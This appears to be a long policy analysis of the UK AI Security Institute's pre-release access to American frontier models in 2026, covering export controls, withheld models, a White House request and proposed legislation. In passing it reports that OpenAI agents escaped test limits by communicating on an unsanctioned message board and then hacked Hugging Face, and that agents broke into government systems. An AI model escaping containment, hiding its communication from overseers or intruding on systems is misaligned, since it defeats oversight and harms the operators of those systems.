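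President Trump also signed an executive order on testing models' hacking abilities. Under the order, officials will design a test to decide which models it covers, and will ask developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before release. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* reported that developers' cooperation would be voluntary.

The government used much stronger powers in June. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. It offered Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* recorded that Anthropic suspended access to both on 12 June, after the government issued an export-control directive. Export controls are legal limits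 on supplying technology to foreigners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the directive amounted to a ban on foreign users, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, which Anthropic played down as "potential narrow, non-universal". The models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. According to ITPro, Anthropic had also offered the US government expanded early access to its models. Some limits on Mythos 5 may have remained, since The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions Washington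 lifting the controls only on Fable 5.

The institute had tested both models before their launch, so the June controls did not stop that testing. Neither government seems to have said whether the institute could keep using the models during the suspension.

Meanwhile, the White House was becoming involved in other launches. In late June, its science policy office and its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

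By mid-July, according to CNBC, the administration was deciding who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the programmes through which the two companies share their strongest hacking models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, noted that the White House called participation "voluntary" and that CNBC's two sources disagreed.

The companies had some influence over the rules. Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft of the administration's testing framework and asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference. The White House agreed. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that, as of August, nobody who attended the White House meeting on the framework had publicly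 described a final agreement. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework covered foreign testers.

British politicians had some warning. In July, researchers from Oxford told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, and cited the export controls as an example of how quickly access could change. The next day, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes both warnings, which were more about Britain's general use of AI than about safety testing.

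### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 alongside Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards. Its announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to "expand access to a broader set of domestic and international partners" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The passages Stan quoted do not mention the institute.

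About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, though comparable American organisations had. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, wrote that people familiar with the matter told the newspaper the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a fear that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

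The limited release does not explain the institute's lack of early access, because Mythos 5 had also gone to only a small group of partners and the institute had still tested it before launch. Anthropic also let other outsiders examine the new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, reports work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and by three organisations that attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking them. The card's table of contents lists no section on the British institute.

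Anthropic's own results show why the institute would have wanted to test the model. The company reported that the two new models were the most capable overall at hacking of any it had released. Given known flaws in an older version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 wrote fully working attack code in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, from "very low" to "low", because its models had recently misbehaved during hacking tests.

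The institute could presumably use Fable 5.1 once it went on general sale, but only with the extra safeguards in place.

### GPT-6 Astra and the European agency

The institute did get early access to another American model at about the same time. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that "only last week" the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This was the British government's main response to the Financial Times report. The spokesperson still described Anthropic as a partner.

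The Next Web (2026) reported on 4 September that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. The institute's tests "before public release" may therefore have come before the first stage or between the two, when some organisations outside OpenAI already had the model. If the institute did all its work in that one week, it had time for little more than the lightest tier of tests it described in 2024.

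Anthropic also gave the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to one of its powerful hacking models. In September, after months of talks, ENISA began testing Mythos 5, a Claude model released in June. Bloomberg reported that the agency still did not have the newest model, Mythos 5.1.

### Whether Mythos 5.1 was the first model withheld

This was not the first time that a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, although the Financial Times called it the first, according to The Next Web. Google told TIME in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it, and Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models without prior testing by the institute.

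Claude 3 is also a counterexample to a narrower version of the claim. ITPro wrote that the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called it the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Both are right only about the period after Anthropic began giving regular access in late 2024, and even for that period the public record does not cover every Claude model.

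Mythos 5.1 is the first known case in which a developer that normally cooperated with the institute held back a model while the US government was helping to decide who could have it. Reporters attributed the earlier cases to unsettled terms, worries about delay or the company's own choices.

### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Since officials from both governments confirmed the request, there is little doubt that the White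 House made it.

The administration official said the US wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The aim was to secure American computer systems before sharing the models with partners.

Restricting early access makes some sense. The first users of a model that is very good at finding software flaws can repair their own systems before anyone else can look for the same flaws, and every additional organisation that holds an unreleased model gives thieves another target. But the institute was asking to test the models, not to release them to the British public, and it already limits each test to a named list of staff. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the institute's partners, also has an interest in finding flaws in widely used software early, and Britain and the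 US run much of the same software.

The official's account of the policy is also hard to reconcile with the record. The institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and GPT-6 Astra in September. American officials may have tested all three first and left the British enough time to test them before launch. Otherwise, the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

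Even a rule that only lets American testers go first can deny British testers early access. If a developer launches a model as soon as the Americans have finished, British testers receive it after release, or perhaps not at all if the developer supplies it only to American organisations.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have complied so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model, according to Stan.

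The request is probably the reason the institute did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was coordinating access with the US government, and Politico treated the model as an example of compliance. But the published accounts do not date the request, and Anthropic has not confirmed the connection.

### Whether Anthropic refused twice

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Kelly linked the White House's request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September.

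Only the refusal over Mythos 5.1 has evidence behind it. Kelly based the second refusal, over Opus 5.5, on Politico's report, which showed that the White House had made a request but not that Anthropic had kept the model from the institute. ITPro's own headline said only that the companies "could" withhold models. Stan, writing about the same Politico report, named Mythos 5.1 as the model Anthropic had withheld and did not mention a second one.

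Anthropic may still have withheld Opus 5.5 from British testers before launch. The request was probably in force when the model came out, and neither the company nor the institute seems to have said publicly whether the testers had early access. The same is true of OpenAI's two models.

### Outside reactions

Most of the outside reaction came in early September, before Politico revealed the White House's role. In one of several responses collected by The Next Web, Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, called the news "just the start of what is to come". He thought any British AI strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of testing bodies could look like an attempt to govern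 American technology from abroad.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety than about Britain's standing. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a rule that denies the British access until the Americans have finished testing means that the better-equipped body tests late or not at all.

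Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing. A British law might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic at first supplied that model only to American organisations, but it would have been more likely to cover Fable 5.1.

The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. The administration official who spoke to Politico instead cited the security of American systems, and nothing in the reporting connects the request to online speech.

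### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the White House. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, interpreted this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

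Narayan confirmed the outcome the next day. He said that Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access and that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg pressed him, he would not guarantee that the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Both quotations are from Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

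He had been just as cautious with MPs in July, and the reversal gave him little reason to change his mind. The White House had made its request without public notice and dropped it within weeks of the press finding out, and it could do the same again. Neither government appears to have published any terms, so it is unclear whether the Americans still test first or how much time the institute can expect before a launch.

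There are two accounts of what changed the administration's mind. The Telegraph said Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Both may be true, but both come from British sources, and the White House may have had its own reasons.

### Models released since September

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after Narayan's announcement. This time, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

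The institute almost certainly tested the model before launch. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published two days after the release, goes through Anthropic's system card in order and includes the heading "UK AISI Testing (6.5.7)", where the number is that of the card's section. System cards mainly cover tests from before release, and two days would have been very little time to run new tests and add the results. The section is in the card's chapter on alignment, so at least some of the institute's work examined whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends.

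Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model, so findings about its abilities and tendencies apply to both. Those findings do not show whether the institute also tested the extra safeguards on Fable 5.2, the version the public uses.

There is no comparable evidence for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, and Narayan expected access to continue, so the institute may well have received the newer model early too. But neither OpenAI nor the institute seems to have confirmed this.

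| Model | Release in 2026 | Institute's access before release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None | The Next Web, citing the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September, in stages | Yes, before public release | Cabinet Office statement to ITPro |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | No public evidence | Refusal implied by Kelly but not shown |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | No public evidence | None |
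| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Almost certainly | System card section listed by Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Autumn | No public evidence | None |

In September The Next Web proposed judging the Mythos 5.1 decision by whether the institute got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. The result depends on which model counts as the next one. It is not known whether the institute got Opus 5.5 early. It did get Mythos 5.2, which would make Mythos 5.1 an exception. But Anthropic gave it that access after the White House had withdrawn its objection, so this does not show what the company would do if the White House objected again.

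### Whether withholding a model at Washington's request breaks a promise

Anthropic did not break any published written commitment by withholding Mythos 5.1. The Seoul commitments do not require a company to give the UK institute a model, and the Bletchley testing statement leaves external testing to the government of the country where a model is developed. Having American officials test American models first fits that wording quite well.

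Sunak and Paul Scully, however, mentioned no exception for a foreign government's objections when they described the promises in 2023. If Anthropic promised to let the institute test every frontier model before release, it broke that promise on 1 September, and the White House's request is an excuse for breaking it. If it promised only early access to some models, it had already kept that promise several times.

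The strength of the excuse depends on how much choice Anthropic had. A legal order such as the June directive would be an almost complete excuse, since nobody expects a company to break its own country's law to keep a voluntary promise abroad. The press described the later approach as a request, and no report mentions a legal penalty for refusing. Anthropic could formally have said no, but it would have been refusing a government that had forced it to suspend two models less than three months before the launch of Mythos 5.1. That pressure excuses a good deal, but it also shows that a promise to Britain depended on Washington's willingness to let the company keep it.

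Anthropic had more control over what it told people. It could have said at launch that the institute had not tested the model, and why, unless the White House had asked it to keep the request quiet. The public found out from the Financial Times. The company may have told the institute privately, in which case it failed the British government less than it failed everyone else. Google had been no more open about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it had no known government request to cite as a reason.

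OpenAI received the same request, but there is no evidence that it withheld a model because of it.

The institute says it has secured access agreements with the major developers. These would be a better guide to the companies' obligations than the speeches of 2023, because they are more recent and the companies themselves agreed to them. They might require a developer to share every new model, or they might let it withhold one when its own government objects. Neither side has published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic breached its agreement or used an exception in it.

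## Why the promises were hard to enforce

A company that withheld a model from the institute broke no British law, and the published texts were too vague to show that it had broken a promise. At each launch, the company could decide whether a test was worth having, based on what it would cost, what the company would learn, and how much trouble would follow if people found out that it had skipped the test.

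### A cost comparison

Suppose a test would hold up a launch, and call the cost of that delay D. Let B be whatever the company gains from the test, such as finding a flaw before its customers do. If the company skips the test, there is a probability p that the public finds out, and the company then suffers a loss L in sales, reputation or political trouble. Testing costs the company D − B overall, while skipping costs it p × L on average. A company that cares only about money gains by skipping when:

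D − B > p × L

The figures in this example are invented. A developer expects to earn £20 million a week from a new model, and the institute needs two weeks of testing that the developer had not planned for, so the delay would cost £40 million. The developer puts the chance of being exposed for skipping the test at 30% and the resulting loss at £50 million, which gives an expected loss of £15 million. If the test brings the developer no benefit, skipping it saves £25 million on average.

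| Invented case | Net cost of testing | Expected cost of skipping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | £40 million | £15 million | Skip |
| Earlier access cuts the delay to half a week | £10 million | £15 million | Test |
| Compulsory disclosure makes exposure certain | £40 million | £50 million | Test |
| £100 million fine, but only if the public finds out | £40 million | £45 million | Test |
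| £30 million fine every time | £40 million | £45 million | Test |
| Test results worth £30 million to the developer | £10 million | £15 million | Test |

Earlier access works because the institute can test a late checkpoint while the developer finishes its own checks. In this example, the developer would accept any test that delayed the launch by less than about five days.

Compulsory disclosure works only if somebody reacts to what the developer discloses. If exposure would cost the developer £10 million instead of £50 million, it would publish the embarrassing facts and launch on time. The wording of the rule also matters. If the developer had to state only whether the institute had access, it could hand over the model for a single day, at a cost of about £3 million, and truthfully answer yes.

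The fine needed depends on who has to notice the offence. If the government could act only after a newspaper exposed the company, the fine would have to exceed £83 million to make up for the 70% chance of not being caught. But the institute always knows which models it has not received. A regulator using the institute's records could impose the fine every time, so any fine above £25 million would be enough.

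The cost of waiting for a test also depends on whether rivals have to wait. In September 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four developers to give evidence and planned to ask, among other things, what prevents "a race to the bottom in safety" (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Much of the invented £20 million a week might be business lost to a competitor that launches first. If three quarters of it were, a two-week delay imposed on every developer would cost each of them only £10 million. Every developer would accept the test if the others had to wait too, but would still skip it if it had to wait alone.

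### What skipping a test has cost in practice

Nobody outside the companies knows the real values, but the record suggests that L is small. It took a little over five months for the public to learn that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its launch. By then Google had revised the model more than once, so the news came too late to affect anyone's decision about the March version.

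The known penalties for Google were a critical letter from about 60 parliamentarians and some bad press. No customer or government department is known to have dropped the company as a result, and in December it announced a wider research partnership with the institute. The damaging fact became public because Google answered a question from TIME. If Google had kept ignoring reporters, as it had in April, the public might still not know.

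Anthropic's failure to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release came to light much faster, about a week after the release. The consequences were again mild. The Cabinet Office continued to describe Anthropic as a partner, and the company had the White House's request as an excuse once Politico reported it. The request also gave Anthropic a reason to withhold the model that the simple formula leaves out, because sharing it could have damaged the company's relations with a government that had forced it to suspend two products in June.

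These cases can't be used to estimate p, because they include only the skipped tests that became public. For several launches by Meta and xAI, there is no public evidence of whether the institute had access. If either company withheld a model, it has so far faced no consequences.

None of this shows that Google or Anthropic made this comparison themselves. Google may have been late because its staff treated an "experimental" release as exempt, or because nobody arranged the test in time. Whatever the cause, the comparison explains why a company had little reason to fix the problem.

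### How companies score on other voluntary commitments

The institute's access to models is too poorly documented to score, but researchers have scored companies on related promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades 16 companies on what each has publicly disclosed about its conduct. It uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the American government starting in 2023.

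The 16 companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A company may have scored zero on that rubric because its security was poor or because it had good security but didn't disclose it, since the researchers could count only public evidence. Both explanations fit the companies' incentives. Outsiders can't see how well a company guards its weights, so it risks little by neglecting them and gains little by describing what it does. It is similarly hard for outsiders to see what access a company gives the institute to its models.

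The Seoul commitments required each company to publish a safety framework, which was easier to check. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

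That grade measures quality rather than whether the companies kept a promise. All twelve had published something, as they had promised at Seoul, and the grading criteria are stricter than anything they signed. Still, the two results together suggest that companies tend to do the visible part of a voluntary commitment and largely decide for themselves how well to do it.

### Why three companies shared models anyway

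OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all given the institute models before release several times, though no law required it. The institute would have received almost nothing if delaying a release always hurt companies badly and being exposed for breaking a promise always did them little harm.

Part of the explanation is that a test need not delay a launch. Anthropic gave the institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, and nothing suggests that it postponed the launch to allow for testing. When the institute works in whatever time is left, the company loses little or nothing to delay, and gives up only staff time and accepts some risk of a leak. A record of frequent access is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, since a company can cooperate regularly and sincerely on these terms without ever losing a day of sales.

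The companies also benefit from outside testing. In its 2024 account of its first year, the AI Security Institute argued that outside tests give developers a fuller picture of a model's abilities and safeguards than they may get themselves, and independent support for their safety claims. It added that a state body can contribute knowledge of national security threats. A private firm can attack a chatbot's filters, but it is unlikely to know what intelligence agencies know about the people trying to build a weapon.

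OpenAI and Anthropic have credited government testers with finding weaknesses that the companies then fixed, and such faults are expensive to discover after a launch. The government also said, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament, that the institute's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment".

This benefit looks larger after an embarrassing accident, when a developer has more reason to want a second opinion on its next model. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026)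 and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. But these agents escaped during a test, so a check shortly before public release might have come too late to prevent the hack.

Reputation probably matters more to some companies than others. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models. Skipping a test is more embarrassing for a company that says such things. That may help explain why Anthropic shares its models regularly, while there is no public evidence that xAI does. But Anthropic's concern for its reputation did not prevent the Mythos 5.1 episode, also in September.

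A company that hopes to sell to a government also has a commercial reason to help that government's testers, even if the tests find nothing. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one that July, both partly about using AI in public services. Google DeepMind's partnership that December also covered more than safety.

On 13 October 2026, Parliament had a chance to ask the companies about their promises. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists senior policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as witnesses. MPs questioned them about how they work with the institute, straight after hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The committee's account the next day, *House of Commons Committee opens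 major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), focuses on disagreements among the witnesses. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained of "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe".

That disarray fits the rest of the record. Three of the four companies in the room had been giving the institute early access, so they evidently agreed that testing was useful to them, but they didn't agree on what anyone should have to do. Anthropic's clearest later statement to the committee came in a letter of 4 December (White 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, wrote that Anthropic greatly valued its work with the institute on "the safety and security of our models", but made no commitment about the next model.

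Keeping test results private also encourages developers to take part, because a test can produce evidence against the company that agreed to it. If the institute finds a serious flaw and the developer launches anyway, the headlines are worse than if it had skipped the test. Keeping the findings private greatly reduces that risk. Publishing everything would make both skipping a test and taking one riskier for developers.

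### Why the institute has little reason to complain

The institute is the only body that always knows when a company has failed to send it a model, but it also has the most to lose by saying so.

If a developer launches a model without giving the institute access, a public complaint cannot recover the lost weeks of pre-deployment testing. It might also annoy the developer enough that it withholds the next model or provides a worse version. In that single case, the institute does better by keeping quiet and negotiating. A reputation for always complaining would make companies take more care, but the institute can build one only by accepting the damage the first few times. Companies can work this out too, so they have little reason to fear a complaint.

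A standard solution to this kind of problem is to make disclosure automatic. If the government published a list of tested and untested launches every quarter, no company could treat its own entry as a hostile act. MPs on the science committee came close to proposing this in May 2024, when they wanted ministers to identify every company that withheld a model from testing, according to Wired-Gov. The government elected that July did not do so.

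Ministers have sometimes praised all the companies together. In a Commons debate in May 2026, one minister called the institute one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models", according to Westminster Brief. There is no public evidence that Meta or xAI gave it a model before release. Such praise gives a company that shared nothing the same credit as one that spent months helping the testers.

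People close to the institute rarely discuss the problem in public. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, came nearest when he told MPs that Britain's ability to get models was "very tenuous". In 2024, people at the institute who privately disputed Politico's story reportedly felt unable to correct it on the record. Critics such as Cavanaugh and Camilleri are blunter, writing that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added that even with access, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

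Consistent with this explanation, the institute does not appear ever to have announced, on its own initiative, that a named company withheld a model. The known cases came out through the press, and Henry de Zoete acknowledged the missing Anthropic model only after reporters had written about it. In its 2024 account, the institute wrote that outside evaluators draw legitimacy from their independence and lack of conflicts of interest. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its next test has a conflict of interest, even if nobody acts on it.

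There is also evidence on the other side. The institute publishes findings that companies might prefer to keep private, including how well their models can hack. By July 2026 the limits on its tests of GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were also public, which amounted to polite criticism of the access it got. OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra before public release in September, and Anthropic almost certainly gave it the next Fable and Mythos models in the autumn.

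Publicity from others has, if anything, been followed by better access. Google shared Gemini 3 early after the row over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted, access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report of the White House request and the Telegraph's report of the reversal. If the request was why the institute missed Mythos 5.1, the restriction had been in force for at least three weeks before the press found out. It ended less than three weeks afterwards.

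No company is known to have cut the institute off in revenge, but the fear of retaliation is untested because the institute is not known to have provoked a company either. A developer could also retaliate less obviously than by refusing access. It could send the ordinary version of a model instead of one without safeguards, or send it four days before launch instead of fourteen, and outsiders would probably never notice. But a developer that punished the institute would lose tests that it finds useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they benefit a good deal from those tests, and if they mean it, the institute could probably complain more than it does without much risk of retaliation.

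Several of the people who negotiated the 2023 arrangement, and who might have been able to say what the companies promised, now have ties to Anthropic. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, has taken a global lobbying role there. In her letter, Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest because he also planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Lord Booth-Smith, who gave evidence for Anthropic in October, was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, and Sunak became an adviser to the company in 2025. Nothing suggests that any of them has concealed a promise, but the best witnesses to a verbal agreement with Anthropic now have an interest in how people judge its conduct.

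### The terms that private evaluators get

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published terms for outside evaluators that were more specific than anything public about the British institute.

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, an American nonprofit, would have access much like that of its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

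OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed beforehand and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI let in more organisations, while Anthropic appears to have given one of them deeper access and kept somewhat less control over what it writes.

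Both arrangements are voluntary, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. Publishing the terms still helps, because if Anthropic tried to block a METR report, METR could point to a sentence in which the company said it had no veto. The British institute has access agreements with the same companies, but outsiders cannot read them, so it cannot appeal to public opinion in the same way.

The redaction clause was first tested when METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration. Although these findings are uncomfortable for a company worried about the speed of AI development, Anthropic let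 METR publish them and broadly agreed with them.

Parliament then tried to see the redacted passages, and Byrne wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White replied a week later that the passages were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She said the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

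Private evaluators may also weaken the institute's bargaining position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted American nonprofits among the institute's growing competition. If METR or Apollo can find most of the flaws the institute would find, the extra benefit of a British test shrinks, and so does B in the cost comparison. Meta had eight outside organisations examine Muse Spark, and the institute was not among them.

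Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that the institute make itself useful in ways that don't depend on early access. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, its free testing software, and it could help set the standards that British testing firms have to meet. It could also research how to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing, and might be trusted as a go-between in this work because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. All this would give companies another reason to stay on good terms with the institute, but it would not get the institute a model that a company had decided to withhold. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also acknowledged that setting up a British testing industry would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

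## Attempts to make access a legal duty

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment that month in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass. By October 2026 it had still not introduced the law, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026).

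### The bill that never appeared

Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, said the party would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws. If he meant the Seoul commitments, making them law would not have given the institute access to models, because the commitments do not require companies to share any.

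The promise of a statutory footing for the institute was just as open to interpretation, since an Act could make the institute permanent without giving it power over anyone. ControlAI wanted the institute to become a regulator that could enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written while the government was drafting a bill, recommended a narrow law on frontier models that left technical details such as model access to be settled later. It also recommended that a body other than the institute do the regulating. Separating testing from regulation makes sense because a developer may be less willing to tell its tester about a known weakness if the tester can fine it.

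The bill had still not arrived in July 2025, when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government had yet to keep its promise. They proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. That October, an MP asked ministers to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. The answer, published on Parallel Parliament, described the institute's voluntary work but gave no assessment. In a December debate (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025), an MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament, and asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute.

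Keir Starmer's government did some work on compulsory pre-release testing, but the Guardian reported in September 2026, after Starmer had left office, that this work had lapsed.

Parliament passed one relevant law in this period, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Rough noted in October that ministers had not used this power. It looks poorly suited to obtaining an unreleased model for hacking or biology tests, which have little to do with illegal content.

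### "Guardrails for growth"

Parliamentary committees called for AI legislation in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called the existing law "patchy and confused" and objected that developers could pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. It focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and redress, but it wanted the law to target the companies that build AI, as any duty to share models would also have to.

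The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt with access directly in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. The committee had heard evidence from the developers, the institute and senior officials at its October hearing. It has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

The MPs argued for regulation partly on economic grounds. They wrote that Britain will benefit from AI only if people and businesses trust it, and that agents breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems had damaged that trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributed the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent, and wanted to protect both. But it concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament.

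The lack of statutory powers for model access is second on the MPs' list of ten gaps, and the usefulness of an access power depends on several of the others. The MPs also found that Britain has no independent verification of safety claims, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, and no power to restrict or halt a launch. With an access power alone, the institute could find a serious flaw in a model and the company could still launch it. A peer told Parliament that something like this had already happened with Fable 5, which the institute had tested voluntarily.

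A power to halt a launch would be of little use without access to the model, because ministers would have to rely on the developer's account of the danger. The committee listed internal use as a separate gap. Companies can use a model for their own research long before they release it, so a duty that starts at release would not cover that period.

The committee did not think one law could close all ten gaps. It set out five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together.

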